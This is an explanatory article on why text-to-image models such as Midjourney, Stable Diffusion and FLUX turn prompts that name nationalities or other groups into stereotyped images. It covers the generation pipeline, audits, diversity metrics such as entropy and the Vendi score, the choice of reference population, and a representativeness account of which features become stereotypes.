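# Why text-to-image models turn demographic prompts into stereotypes

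## From prompt to image, and what collapse means

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, FLUX and the image generators inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned pictures, many of them from the web. People use the generated images for illustration, advertising and stock photography. When a prompt names a nationality, an ethnicity or another demographic group, these models often return much the same stereotyped picture repeatedly.

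The news site Rest of World, for example, used Midjourney to make 100 images from the prompt "An Indian person" for *How AI Reduces the World to Stereotypes* (2023). Ninety-nine seemed to show a man, almost all of the subjects looked over 60, and 92 wore a pagri (a type of turban) or something similar. About half of India's people are women, and the median age is under 30. Sangeeta Kamat, a professor who has studied higher education in India, told the site that many of the men resembled a sadhu, a kind of spiritual guru, but that the clothing was "excessive and atypical" even for a sadhu.

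Midjourney has released newer versions since then, but the example is still useful because it has several faults at once. Women are missing, the men look alike, and the costume is overdone. These faults may have different causes, and finding them requires knowing how a prompt becomes an image.

### The pipeline

In many services, a language model called a prompt rewriter changes the user's prompt before the image model receives it. It may expand "an Indian person" into a paragraph about clothing, light and background. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), for instance, describes a "thinking mode" in which a reasoning model works on a basic prompt before the final image appears. Rewriting is optional, and someone who runs an open model at home can skip it.

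The text then goes to a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into numbers, called an embedding, for the image model to work from. Older systems use CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, or T5, which learned from text alone. Several newer ones, including Qwen-Image, SANA 1.5 and FLUX.2, use a language model for this job, often with a system prompt: fixed instructions on how to interpret or expand what the user typed. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical*, write the whole process as two steps:

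e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

Here u is the user's prompt, s the system prompt, f the text encoder and e the embedding. The image generator g takes e and random noise ε and produces the picture x. The user controls only u. The generator gets all its information about the request from e, so if encoding adds an association, such as "male" for "botanist", the generator treats it as part of the request.

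The generator in most open systems is a diffusion model or its close relative, a flow model. Both learn by repairing damaged pictures. In the flow version, training takes a real picture x₀ and blends it with noise:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the picture is clean, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the embedded caption, and is trained to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps against the predicted direction. Older diffusion models blend in different proportions and usually predict the noise itself, but they also go from noise to picture step by step. Most models do this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

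Commercial services add checks around the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes separate policy checks on the request and the finished image. Such checks can reduce the number of pictures of people that users and auditors see. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 1,831 scene descriptions to several generators. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of its requests, and most of those prompts concerned race, religion or profession.

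### What the noise should do

For any given prompt, a generator defines a probability distribution that makes some images likelier than others, and each run draws one image from it. The conditional distribution, p(x|c), describes the images the model makes for a prompt c. The unconditional distribution, p(x), describes what it makes for an empty prompt, which could be a face, a bicycle or a page of text. Developers can train one network to model both by blanking out a share of the captions during training. Classifier-free guidance, a standard sampling method, uses both by pushing each denoising step away from the empty-prompt prediction and towards the prompted one.

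The probability in p(x|c) is concentrated in modes, which are clusters of similar images that the model makes often. Ideally, "an Indian person" would have many modes, such as students in jeans, women in office clothes, farmers, brides, and old men in turbans.

The noise determines which cluster a run ends in. At the first step, the blend holds no information about any picture, so the network's best prediction points towards an average of everything that fits the prompt, which would look like a blur. A small difference in the starting noise then tilts the next prediction slightly towards one cluster. The following step continues from there, and after some steps the run can no longer reach most of the alternatives. If the network has learned its distribution exactly and the steps are small enough, the share of noise draws that end in a cluster equals that cluster's probability. A model that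 gives women half the probability should therefore produce about 50 images of women in 100 runs, with different faces.

*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) treats this variety as the normal behaviour of a diffusion model and looks for exceptions, prompts that give nearly the same picture each time despite independent noise. Other work suggests that the exceptions are not so rare. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) found "surprisingly little visual variation" when they sampled the same prompt repeatedly with SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, two models built to produce an image in very few steps. Their prompts covered images in general, so some of the sameness in pictures of people may not be specific to people.

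The people in photographs captioned "Indian" are not a random sample of Indians, so even a generator that reproduced its training pictures perfectly would not show a random sample. Narrow outputs can come from narrow data, from a model that narrows broad data, or from both.

### Skew, homogeneity and caricature

The three faults in the Midjourney images are skew, homogeneity and caricature. Skew is a difference between a group's or feature's share of the images and its share of a stated reference population. Homogeneity is low variation among images from the same prompt. Caricature is exaggeration of the features that set a group apart from other people.

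An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose half the people in a country called Veldia are women, and one in ten Veldians wears a wide felt hat that hardly anyone wears elsewhere. The first row below describes photographs of 100 randomly chosen Veldians, and each of the other rows describes 100 images generated from the prompt "a Veldian person". The last column gives the average similarity between two pictures in the set, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

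| Set of 100 pictures | Women | People in the hat | Hat width (real hat = 1) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Veldians | 50 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Skew only | 90 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Homogeneity only | 50 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Caricature only | 50 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| All of them together | 5 | 95 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The second row has far too many women, but they are 90 different women. In the third, every count is right, but the same two faces appear repeatedly in front of the same wall. The fourth set is varied and has the right number of hats, but each is nearly twice as wide as any hat in Veldia. The last row shows collapse, which is the concentration of a prompt's images on a few similar, stereotyped pictures. Of all the rows, it is the closest to what Rest of World got for "an Indian person".

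The categories in the table are harder to separate in practice. Skew depends on which features we count. The homogeneous set has no skew in gender or hats, but if only two faces recur, it must be badly skewed in age, build or some other feature nobody listed. Caricature also overlaps with skew. Ninety-five hats instead of ten is a skew, and it is also a caricature because the hat distinguishes Veldians from their neighbours. Ninety women instead of fifty is only a skew, since women are no more typical of Veldia than of anywhere else.

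Whether a set of images counts as skewed can depend on what it is compared with. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of occupations with US labour statistics. A classifier labelled 99% of the "software developer" images as white, while 56% of American software developers identified as white. Park and colleagues instead compare their images with a uniform distribution, in which every category has an equal share. A set of developer images that was 56% white would show no skew by the first standard but would by the second. Neither standard is wrong, but a skew figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

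Homogeneity can be measured by comparing the generated images with each other, without data on an outside population. The usual method uses a separate network to turn each image into a vector, then averages the similarity over pairs. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) does this once for the whole image and once for the face alone, which is sensible because repeated backgrounds are a different problem from repeated faces. The paper treats low variety within a group as a signal of stereotyping. This is reasonable, but images can also be very uniform without stereotyping anyone, as passport photographs are.

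Caricature has no such standard measure. The nearest established term is "exoticism", meaning the "over-amplification or over-representation of specific features" of a culture, often at the cost of accuracy. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) takes this concept from earlier work by some of the same researchers and adds a test of persistence. If people from a country wear the same costume to cook, hike and play tennis, the costume is coming from the country's name, because the clothing should change with the activity. This test compares images across prompts, whereas homogeneity concerns repeated images from a single prompt.

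Engineering papers use "collapse" more loosely. Harrington and colleagues use "mode collapse" for low variety alone, and *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses "diversity collapse" in much the same way for FLUX.1-dev and other flow models. A method that fixes collapse in this sense might still produce 100 varied pictures that all show old men in turbans.

### Prompts that name a group and prompts that don't

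A neutral prompt, such as "a lawyer", describes a person without specifying a demographic group. The model has to fill in gender, age and ethnicity, so the natural thing to measure is skew in who appears. An identity prompt, such as "an Irish person", fixes at least one of those attributes in advance. The model still determines which members of the group appear, how much they differ, and whether they look like ordinary people or people in costume.

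Bianchi and colleagues put neutral prompts, such as "a software developer", and identity prompts, such as "an Ethiopian man", under separate headings. Most later measurement has used neutral prompts. Dai and colleagues reviewed the existing benchmarks and found that most measure the model's default on neutral prompts, often with a template such as "a photo of a [profession]". The controlled experiments, which change one part of the pipeline and hold the rest fixed, also mostly use neutral occupation prompts, so their results apply to identity prompts only by inference.

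There is some evidence that the two behaviours are connected. Dai and colleagues wrote a neutral version of each scene, one that asks for the stereotype and one that asks for its opposite. Where all three of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite 54%. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", the model drew a man in every image they sampled. A strong default can therefore persist even when the user explicitly asks for something else. These cases are deliberately hard, because the benchmark keeps only scenes where Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype.

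Park and colleagues added one demographic attribute to occupation prompts ("an Asian botanist" instead of "a botanist") and scored only the attributes that the prompt still left open. Those attributes became more skewed. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, though the prompt mentions neither race nor hair. Naming a group can thus narrow the picture in ways the user didn't request.

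Neither result measures caricature of the named group. A change to the sampler that brings more women into pictures of lawyers might not reduce the turbans in pictures of Indian people. Whatever exaggerates "lawyer" may plausibly also exaggerate "Indian", since the generator receives both as embeddings, but this still has to be tested on identity prompts.

### Which systems work this way

Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Qwen-Image and SANA are all diffusion or flow models with open weights, so outsiders can run them and change their settings. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX.1 with flow matching, which *Out of the Black Forest* calls "a form of diffusion", but published no official technical account of the model, so Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, had to reconstruct the design from the source code. The newer FLUX 3 is also a diffusion model, according to Hugging Face's *FLUX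 3 Model Overview*, a community post.

Autoregressive models build an image as a sequence of tokens, small coded pieces, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. The randomness comes from drawing each token instead of from starting noise, but repeated runs should still give different people. OpenAI (2025) stated that its earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model and that image generation in GPT-4o was autoregressive. That description may be incomplete. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, reported a best guess that a diffusion stage finishes the picture.

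Since then the leading closed developers have disclosed less. OpenAI declined to say whether Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The system card for its successor, Images 2.5, has one general paragraph on training data and nothing on architecture. For Nano Banana 2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) refers readers to the card of the underlying language model and counts image output in tokens, which is consistent with an autoregressive design but doesn't prove it. Midjourney, the source of the 99 Indian men, shares no information about the data behind its models, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. It scored 14 out of 100 on Stanford's transparency index, where the average was 40.

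Outsiders can therefore audit the pictures from closed systems, but they can't switch off one component and see what changes. Nearly all the causal evidence comes from open diffusion and flow models.

Those models can lose variety at several stages. The training pictures and their captions may show only part of a group. The text encoder may tie the group's name to a handful of visual features, and a language-model encoder also adds its system prompt to the input. Guided sampling can concentrate the images on whatever is most typical of the prompt. If the system uses a prompt rewriter, it may add the stereotype to the prompt before the encoder reads it. Later training can also narrow the output. This includes preference tuning, which rewards images that people (or a model of their judgements) prefer, and the extra training that makes a model faster. *TwinFlow* (2025) compares two fast versions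 of Qwen-Image on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. With a single generation step, images from the same prompt differed by an average of 0.50 in one version and 0.30 in the other, Qwen-Image-Lightning, which produced very similar pictures even from different noise.

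## What audits find when a prompt names a group

In most audits of identity prompts, researchers fix a wording, such as "a photo of a Nigerian person", generate a batch of images, and have people or software record what the images show. Batches range from a couple of images to 1,000, and the scoring may cover clothing, skin tone, or only how alike the pictures are. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* (2026) describes a distinction in recent studies between representational bias (who appears) and presentation bias (how a group looks when it does appear). Audits of identity prompts mostly concern presentation bias.

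### The first audits

The study by Bianchi and colleagues, which researchers often cite for stereotypes about nationalities, gives percentages only for neutral prompts such as "a software developer". For prompts that name a group, it gives examples, usually two randomly chosen images per prompt, which show that stereotypes occur but not how often. An American man stood beside a shiny new car, while the Ethiopian and Iraqi men had cars in bad condition. Prompts for an African man with his "fancy house" or "mansion" still produced a hut or a broken structure.

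Larger samples followed in 2023. Luccioni and colleagues' *Stable Bias* combined ethnicities and genders with professions, though it mainly looked for stereotypes about the professions. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, ran 136 prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and generated 50 images for each. They compared the images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors, which in their data ranged from near 0 for unrelated pictures towards 1 for near-identical ones. Images of "a person from Oceania" scored 0.77 against images of Australians and 0.31 against images of Papua New Guineans, although Papua New Guinea is the region's second most populous country. So even when a prompt names a group, the images are skewed towards some of its members.

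The researchers also noticed, unexpectedly, that the software kept blacking out images of women from some countries as unsafe, so they ran a detector for sexualised content. It gave an average probability of 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women.

The Midjourney portraits of "an Indian person", from the same year, belonged to a set of 3,000 images of people, houses, food and other subjects from several countries. In 99 of the 100 pictures of "a Mexican person", the subject wore a sombrero or a similar hat. Longreads' *How AI reduces the world to stereotypes* (2023) notes that the American portraits mostly showed light-skinned women in front of the American flag. Midjourney can therefore stereotype even a group with a huge number of photographs online.

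Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, covered far more ground, with 135 nationalities. They started from an existing list of stereotypes, written as pairs such as (Mexicans, sombrero), and kept the 385 attributes out of 1,994 that all their annotators agreed a picture could show. They then made 15 images per nationality with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators saw each image next to the nationality's stereotyped attributes and an equal number of random ones, and ticked whatever they thought the image depicted. The main result is a ratio:

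θ = (average rate at which annotators ticked stereotyped attributes) / (average rate for random attributes)

On average, θ was about 3. It was 27 for Nigerians, and it had no finite value for some nationalities, including Togolese and Danes, because nobody ticked a random attribute for them.

This ratio is hard to interpret because some of the stereotyped attributes, such as "dark" for Sudanese people and "brown" for Mexicans, would often apply to photographs of real people from those countries too. Without real photographs scored in the same way, we can't tell how much of the threefold difference comes from stereotyping and how much comes from the images resembling the country's people.

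Another experiment in *ViSAGe* partly avoids this problem. Jha and colleagues compared the default pictures of each nationality with two other sets, one made by adding a stereotyped attribute to the prompt ("a poor Bangladeshi person") and the other by adding a non-stereotyped one ("a rich Bangladeshi person"). For 121 of the 135 nationalities, the default pictures were closer to the stereotyped set. Adding "rich" or "poor" clearly changed the pictures of Swiss people but had little visible effect on those of Bangladeshis. Across the Global South, the stereotyped and non-stereotyped sets tended to be very similar. This is good evidence that some nationalities override the rest of the prompt, at least in a model from 2022.

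Some of the most informative early work came from people in the groups depicted. *AI's Regimes of Representation*, a community-centred study of South Asia by Qadri and colleagues, found harmful stereotypes and an "outsiders gaze", according to Jha and colleagues. They also cite Ungless and colleagues, who found that images of non-cisgender people were more stereotyped and more sexualised. Ria Kalluri, who worked on the 2022 Stable Diffusion study and identifies as disabled, asked DALL·E for a disabled person leading a meeting. In Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, Kalluri recalls getting someone "visibly disabled watching a meeting while someone else leads". When the team replaced "disabled" with "blonde", the problem disappeared. Counting the disabled people in those images would have missed the problem, because the disabled person was present but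 not leading the meeting.

### How to measure variety

The simplest measure is the share of images that show an attribute, such as a turban in 92 of 100 images. It's easy to understand, but it only covers attributes that somebody thought to count, and small batches make it noisy. If the true share is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points with 15 images and about 3 with 1,000.

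Entropy combines the shares of all the categories of an attribute into one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of images in category i. Take gender in the Indian portraits, with 99 men, and assume the last picture shows a woman:

H = −0.99 · log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 · log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits

An even split would give 1 bit, so these pictures have about a twelfth of the possible variety in gender. With 92 people in turbans and 8 without, the entropy is 0.40 bits. The reverse split would give the same value, so entropy measures how concentrated the images are, but not whether they are concentrated on the stereotype.

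Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, turn entropy into a score they call Bias Intensity, where 0 means an even spread and 1 means a single category:

BI = 1 − H / log₂ (number of categories)

The Indian portraits would score 0.92 for gender. If the auditor added a third gender category that no image fell into, the same pictures would score 0.95.

Pooling can cause a bigger problem by hiding how uniform each group's images are. Suppose 100 pictures of Mexicans all show sombreros and 100 pictures of Indians all show turbans. Each set has zero entropy for headgear, but the combined set has 1 bit, the maximum for two categories. Kolli and colleagues met a version of this problem when they changed plain prompts for 92 occupations to put the people in unrelated settings. Average Bias Intensity rose from 0.452 to 0.499 when they pooled the occupations, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694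 when they scored each occupation separately and then averaged. The new settings therefore seem to increase stereotyping or slightly reduce it, depending on whether the images are pooled before scoring. Separate scores are the better measure of collapse, because it concerns images from a single prompt.

Measuring pairwise similarity doesn't require a list of attributes, but the result depends on which features the network encodes when it turns images into vectors, and the average may not show how the set is structured. If a set of 100 images consists of 50 copies of one picture and 50 copies of another that has nothing in common with it, the average similarity is about 0.49. A hundred different pictures that all moderately resemble each other can have the same average.

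Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score separates these cases. It starts from the full table of similarities, K, with 1s on the diagonal, and takes the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n, where n is the number of images:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

We can read the Vendi score as the effective number of different images in a set. The 50-and-50 set scores 2, and the set of 100 moderately similar pictures scores about 20. The score still depends on the network that supplies the similarities, and it tends to grow with the number of images, so it is only comparable between batches of the same size.

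Human judgement avoids some of these problems but brings others. Researchers usually report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kolli and colleagues' three annotators reached 0.91 on a fixed list of questions about visible things such as garments and framing. Race is harder to agree on. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 30 people sorted Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers by race and gender, with a kappa of 0.61.

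### Do named groups vary less than unmarked ones?

Many audits suggest that naming a minority makes the pictures more alike. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, tested this with 1,000 SDXL images for each of six racial categories. White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least. The average similarity was 0.61 for Middle Eastern faces and 0.54 for Latino faces. After the researchers trained the model further on varied portraits from Flickr, those figures dropped to 0.41 and 0.39, so such a model can draw more varied faces than SDXL originally did.

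The similarity scores call for caution for two reasons. They come from a network trained to classify race, which may discard differences that don't help distinguish races. The comparison also pools men and women, so a group whose pictures are mostly of men will look more uniform for that reason alone. Still, the sample pictures are consistent with the scores. The Middle Eastern men were all bearded, and the women all seemed to wear traditional dress. The sameness can also influence viewers. In a survey experiment, people who saw pictures of six such men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards than people who saw no images.

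However, "white" is also a named group, so AlDahoul and colleagues show only that images of some named groups vary less than images of others. To test whether images of named groups vary less than images of "a person", we need to score images from that unmarked prompt in the same way.

In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) made 50 images for each of 93 stigmatised identities, from psoriasis to being Muslim, and for a plain "person", with three versions of Stable Diffusion. Every prompt asked for a front-facing photo in daylight against a neutral background, to limit the effects of lighting. Software found the skin in each image and measured its colour. Variety here is the average colour difference (ΔE) between each image's skin tone and the average for its prompt. A ΔE of 0 means identical colours, 100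 means black against white, and people can barely see differences under 5.

| Prompts | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A person", no stigma named | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |
| Ethnicity (7 identities) | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
| Religion (4) | 7.58 | 9.50 | 5.10 |
| Disability (11) | 7.97 | 7.73 | 4.09 |
| Disease (20) | 7.94 | 8.03 | 3.93 |
| Drug use (5) | 8.13 | 10.52 | 6.38 |
| All stigmatised identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |

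The clearest pattern in the table is that skin tones vary less in SDXL than in the older models in every row. Among the categories left out of the table, the only exception was a prompt about being working class or poor, which varied more in SDXL than in SD 2.1. Between SD 1.5 and SDXL, skin-tone variety fell by 40% for the plain "person" prompt and by 30% for the ethnicity prompts. Wilson and colleagues point out that Luccioni and colleagues had already found less visual variety in Stable Diffusion 2.0 than in 1.5.

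The rows show no consistent effect of naming a group on how much the images vary. Images for ethnicity prompts varied less than those for the unmarked prompt in the two older models and slightly more in SDXL. Images for disability and disease prompts varied less in all three models, though the gap in SD 1.5 was tiny. Images for drug-use prompts varied more in all three. The unmarked row comes from a single prompt with 50 images, so small gaps are weak evidence.

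Wilson and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, because 64.82% of SDXL's stigmatised images had a smaller colour difference than the unmarked average (their abstract gives 60.29%). I don't think this figure is enough to support that. In SD 1.5, 60.48% of the stigmatised images also fell below the unmarked average of 7.98, yet their own average was higher, at 8.17. A few images with very unusual skin tones can pull an average up and leave most images below it. This could also have happened with the images from the plain "person" prompt, so a share above 50% doesn't establish that named groups vary less.

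There's also a deeper problem with the comparison. For any numerical feature X, such as the lightness of skin, total variance splits into two parts:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | group)] + Var(E[X | group])

The first term is the average variation within the groups, and the second is the variation between the groups' averages. Images of "a person" can include both kinds, while images of "a Nigerian person" can include only the variation among Nigerians. Even a perfectly accurate generator should therefore show less variety for named groups, on average. But if a model nearly always depicts one group when the prompt names none, those images will also lack variety, and a badly stereotyped group may look no less varied than the default.

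A better test would compare each group's images with real photographs of that group. Wilson and colleagues compared SDXL's images with three collections of real faces, but those collections have no labels for stigmatised identities, so they could only compare the images as a whole, not group by group. For most named groups, it is still unknown whether the images vary less than they should.

### Errors in reading race and gender

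Large audits usually leave the labelling to software, and even modest error rates can distort a lopsided set of images. If a fraction p of the images show women and a classifier mislabels a fraction e of faces in both directions, it reports

measured share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The Indian portraits showed one woman in 100. A classifier that gets the gender of one face in ten wrong would report about 11 women on average. Such errors make a set of nearly uniform portraits look more varied than it is.

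Errors can also be systematic. To label the race of the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures, Bianchi and colleagues averaged CLIP's vectors for real faces in each of three categories, White, Black and Asian, and assigned each generated face to the nearest average. A face that most people would read as Latino or Middle Eastern therefore had to go into one of those three. CLIP is also part of Stable Diffusion, so the generator and the scoring may share associations. Earlier work that Wilson and colleagues cite found that CLIP tends to place mixed-race faces with the more marginalised group.

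AlDahoul and colleagues trained a separate classifier on real faces, which is better, then tested it on SDXL images made from prompts such as "a photo of an Indian". But if SDXL draws every Indian person in a stereotyped way, those faces are easy to recognise, and high accuracy on them is weak evidence that the classifier works on the less obvious faces that appear for "a photo of a person". Wilson and colleagues avoided racial categories and measured only skin colour. That removes one source of error, but their skin-detection software was trained on pictures of celebrities, and they acknowledge that it may perform worse on generated images.

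### Which population to compare with

The choice of reference population can reverse the direction of a skew. SDXL made 10,000 pictures for the prompt "a photo of a person", and AlDahoul and colleagues' classifier labelled the person as white in 47% of them. White people were heavily over-represented compared with the study's uniform target, which gives each of six races about 17%. But they were under-represented compared with a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the training collection, in which 63% were white. Men were over-represented by either comparison, making up 65% of the generated people but half of both the uniform target and the sample.

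A uniform target also depends on how the auditor draws the categories, so it isn't neutral. With AlDahoul and colleagues' six races, a uniform target gives Asian, Indian and Middle Eastern people half of the images together, while Asia has about 60% of the world's population. If an auditor split "white" into northern and southern European, the target would include twice as many white people as people from any other group.

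For identity prompts, real-world statistics are a good baseline for some features. Census data can show that 99 men in 100 pictures misrepresents India's population. But there are no data on how many Mexicans wear a sombrero on an ordinary day, and a uniform target would be silly here because it would treat 50 sombreros in 100 pictures as balanced. *ViSAGe* therefore uses random attributes as its baseline, even though this baseline has a problem with attributes that are true of many people in a country.

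The right reference also depends on what the picture is for. Jha and colleagues leave the choice to developers, based on their intended use, and AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of SDXL that can use any target. I'd use real-world shares to test whether a model misrepresents a country, and a uniform target to test whether everyone has an equal chance of appearing. An auditor shouldn't choose the reference after seeing the results.

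Whether SDXL appears to exaggerate or understate the variety in skin hue depends on which collection of real faces it is compared with. Hue in its images varied 36% more than in the Chicago Face Database, a set of a few hundred portraits, but 46% less than in a collection of celebrity photographs and 56% less than in a collection of faces from Flickr.

### What has improved in newer models

Newer models follow prompts much better than older ones, but there is little evidence that they stereotype less. Dai and colleagues sent the neutral prompts from their benchmark to four generators. A language model that can read images scored the results from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 and checked whether each image matched its prompt. Images matched their prompts 78% of the time for Stable Diffusion 3, 88% for Qwen-Image, 98% for Nano Banana 2 and nearly 100% for GPT Image 2. The stereotype scores hardly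 differed, at 3.2, 3.4, 3.2 and 3.5 respectively.

Dai and colleagues selected these prompts because Qwen-Image produced stereotyped images for them, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. Only about a third of the 4,705 scenes they started with leaned towards the stereotype on Qwen-Image. They also ran GPT Image 2 on its low-quality setting. GPT Image 2 still got the highest score, although the selection didn't favour stereotypes from that model in particular.

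Explicit requests are more like identity prompts. On the benchmark, Qwen-Image followed 72% of requests for the stereotype and 48% of requests for its opposite. The selection of scenes can't explain all of this gap, because Stable Diffusion 3 wasn't used in the selection and had the same problem. In the scenes where Stable Diffusion 3's own default was strongest, its gap reached 59 percentage points.

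The amount of stereotyping a benchmark like this finds depends heavily on which model judges the images. Qwen3-VL labeled 52.5% of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures as showing the stereotype, while GPT-5.4 labeled 37.0% of the same pictures that way. The two agreed on 77% of images and gave opposite answers for only 0.8%. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4 choosing "neither" more often. Both judges found the opposite of the stereotype in about 5% of images or fewer, so the direction of the result is solid, but its size is uncertain. Dai and colleagues also had twelve people rate 300 images, and the human ratings had correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 with those of the judges the team tested.

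The judges were nearly useless for nationality. When prompts explicitly requested each side of a national stereotype, both requests succeeded in 7% of cases according to one judge and 4% according to the other. For the neutral pictures, the judges answered "neither" about nine times in ten. This is a serious gap because nationality produced the most striking examples of collapse in 2023. Dai and colleagues rightly warn against treating a low stereotype rate in such categories as good news.

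Kolli and colleagues tested whether occupational stereotypes persist when the setting changes. They generated 66,240 images with FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, placing people from the 92 occupations at work, in unrelated settings and in no particular setting. Dancers were women in 98–100% of images, depending on the model, and nurses were women in 99%, with almost no change between settings. The prompts name no demographic group, so these results are evidence about the models' defaults. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues use a comparable persistence test for national costume.

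A judge model, GPT-5-mini, labelled these images and agreed well with the human annotators (kappa 0.82). Kolli and colleagues also generated images for prompts such as "a photo of a male bartender" and counted the judge as correct when it reported a man. This check is less convincing because it assumes that the generator followed the prompt. When the generator doesn't, as with Qwen-Image's "woman mover", an accurate judge would be marked wrong.

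The newest closed models produce biased images less often when asked for photos than when asked for storyboards or comics. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, took 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, from an existing test of bias in text generation. Each prompt describes two people and leaves a detail open. For example, a truck driver and an optometrist are both at an event, and the prompt doesn't specify which of them fails to help. The researchers requested each scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, and labelled each image as biased, counter-biased or neutral. Across GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, 25.9% of photos were biased. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The share of biased images was also 7.2 points higher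 in Korean than in English.

Asking for a comic instead of a photo mostly makes neutral pictures rarer, because a comic has to show who did what. For English prompts, 18% of GPT-Image-2's photos were biased, 68% were neutral and 15% were counter-biased, meaning they went against the stereotype. Of its comics, 40% were biased, 16% neutral and 43% counter-biased. GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro were also close to an even split between biased and counter-biased images in English comics, while Nano Banana 2 leaned towards the stereotype by about 9 points. In Korean comics, all four models leaned towards the stereotype, by between 6 and 17 points, so the evidence of a lean is stronger for Korean than for English. Some comics also make the prejudice explicit through speech bubbles and captions.

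A model can also score low on bias because it follows instructions poorly. This was the main reason FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, the two open models in the same test, showed almost no bias. About 94% of their images were neutral, and some Korean prompts produced unrelated pictures of food.

Park, Min and colleagues' labels record the role each person plays in the story, but not what the person looks like. In a separate review of the images, they found purple-dyed hair for mental illness, headphones for autism, and worn-out clothes or military-looking items for a North Korean defector. Many of these associations recurred across photos, storyboards and comics. Because the labels cover only roles, a comic that shows the defector as a hero in worn-out clothes could still count as counter-biased.

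## Which features become a group's stereotype

Audits record which features image generators attach to a group, such as sombreros for Mexicans or beards for Middle Eastern men, but not why those features appear and others don't. Social scientists have asked the same question about the stereotypes that people hold. Their theories don't describe how an image model works, but they are relevant because people took, chose and captioned the pictures it was trained on. The theories make different predictions about which features a stereotype will contain.

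### Distinctive features and common ones

A natural guess is that a stereotype shows the average member of a group, or the commonest kind of member. Neither fits the red-haired Irish person. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, put the share of Irish people with red hair at only 10%. They argue that people overweight whatever is most common in a group relative to a comparison group, even if it is rare in absolute terms. They take the idea, called representativeness, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and write it as a ratio:

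R(t) = P(t | G) / P(t | −G)

Here t is a type, such as red hair, G is the group and −G is the comparison group. According to the theory, the types with the highest ratios come to mind first and so get too much weight. The paper offers several versions of the weighting. In one of them, the believed share of each type is

P*(t | G) = P(t | G) · R(t)^θ / Σₛ P(s | G) · R(s)^θ

where θ is the strength of the distortion and θ = 0 means accurate beliefs. Classifier-free guidance has a similar form, with the empty prompt in place of the comparison group.

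The 2016 paper doesn't give the share of redheads elsewhere, so the first two rows below come from *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017), a later paper by three of the same four authors. The 2017 paper describes its figures for the other hair colours as approximate. The remaining rows apply the formulas.

| | Red | Blond or light brown | Dark brown |
|---|---|---|---|
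| World | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| Irish people | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Representativeness, R | 10 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Believed share, θ = 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| Believed share, θ = 2 | 74% | 24% | 1% |

Dark brown is the most common hair colour among the Irish, but it is even more common elsewhere, so its ratio is below 1. Red is the rarest but has by far the highest ratio. At θ = 2, three out of four imagined Irish people have red hair.

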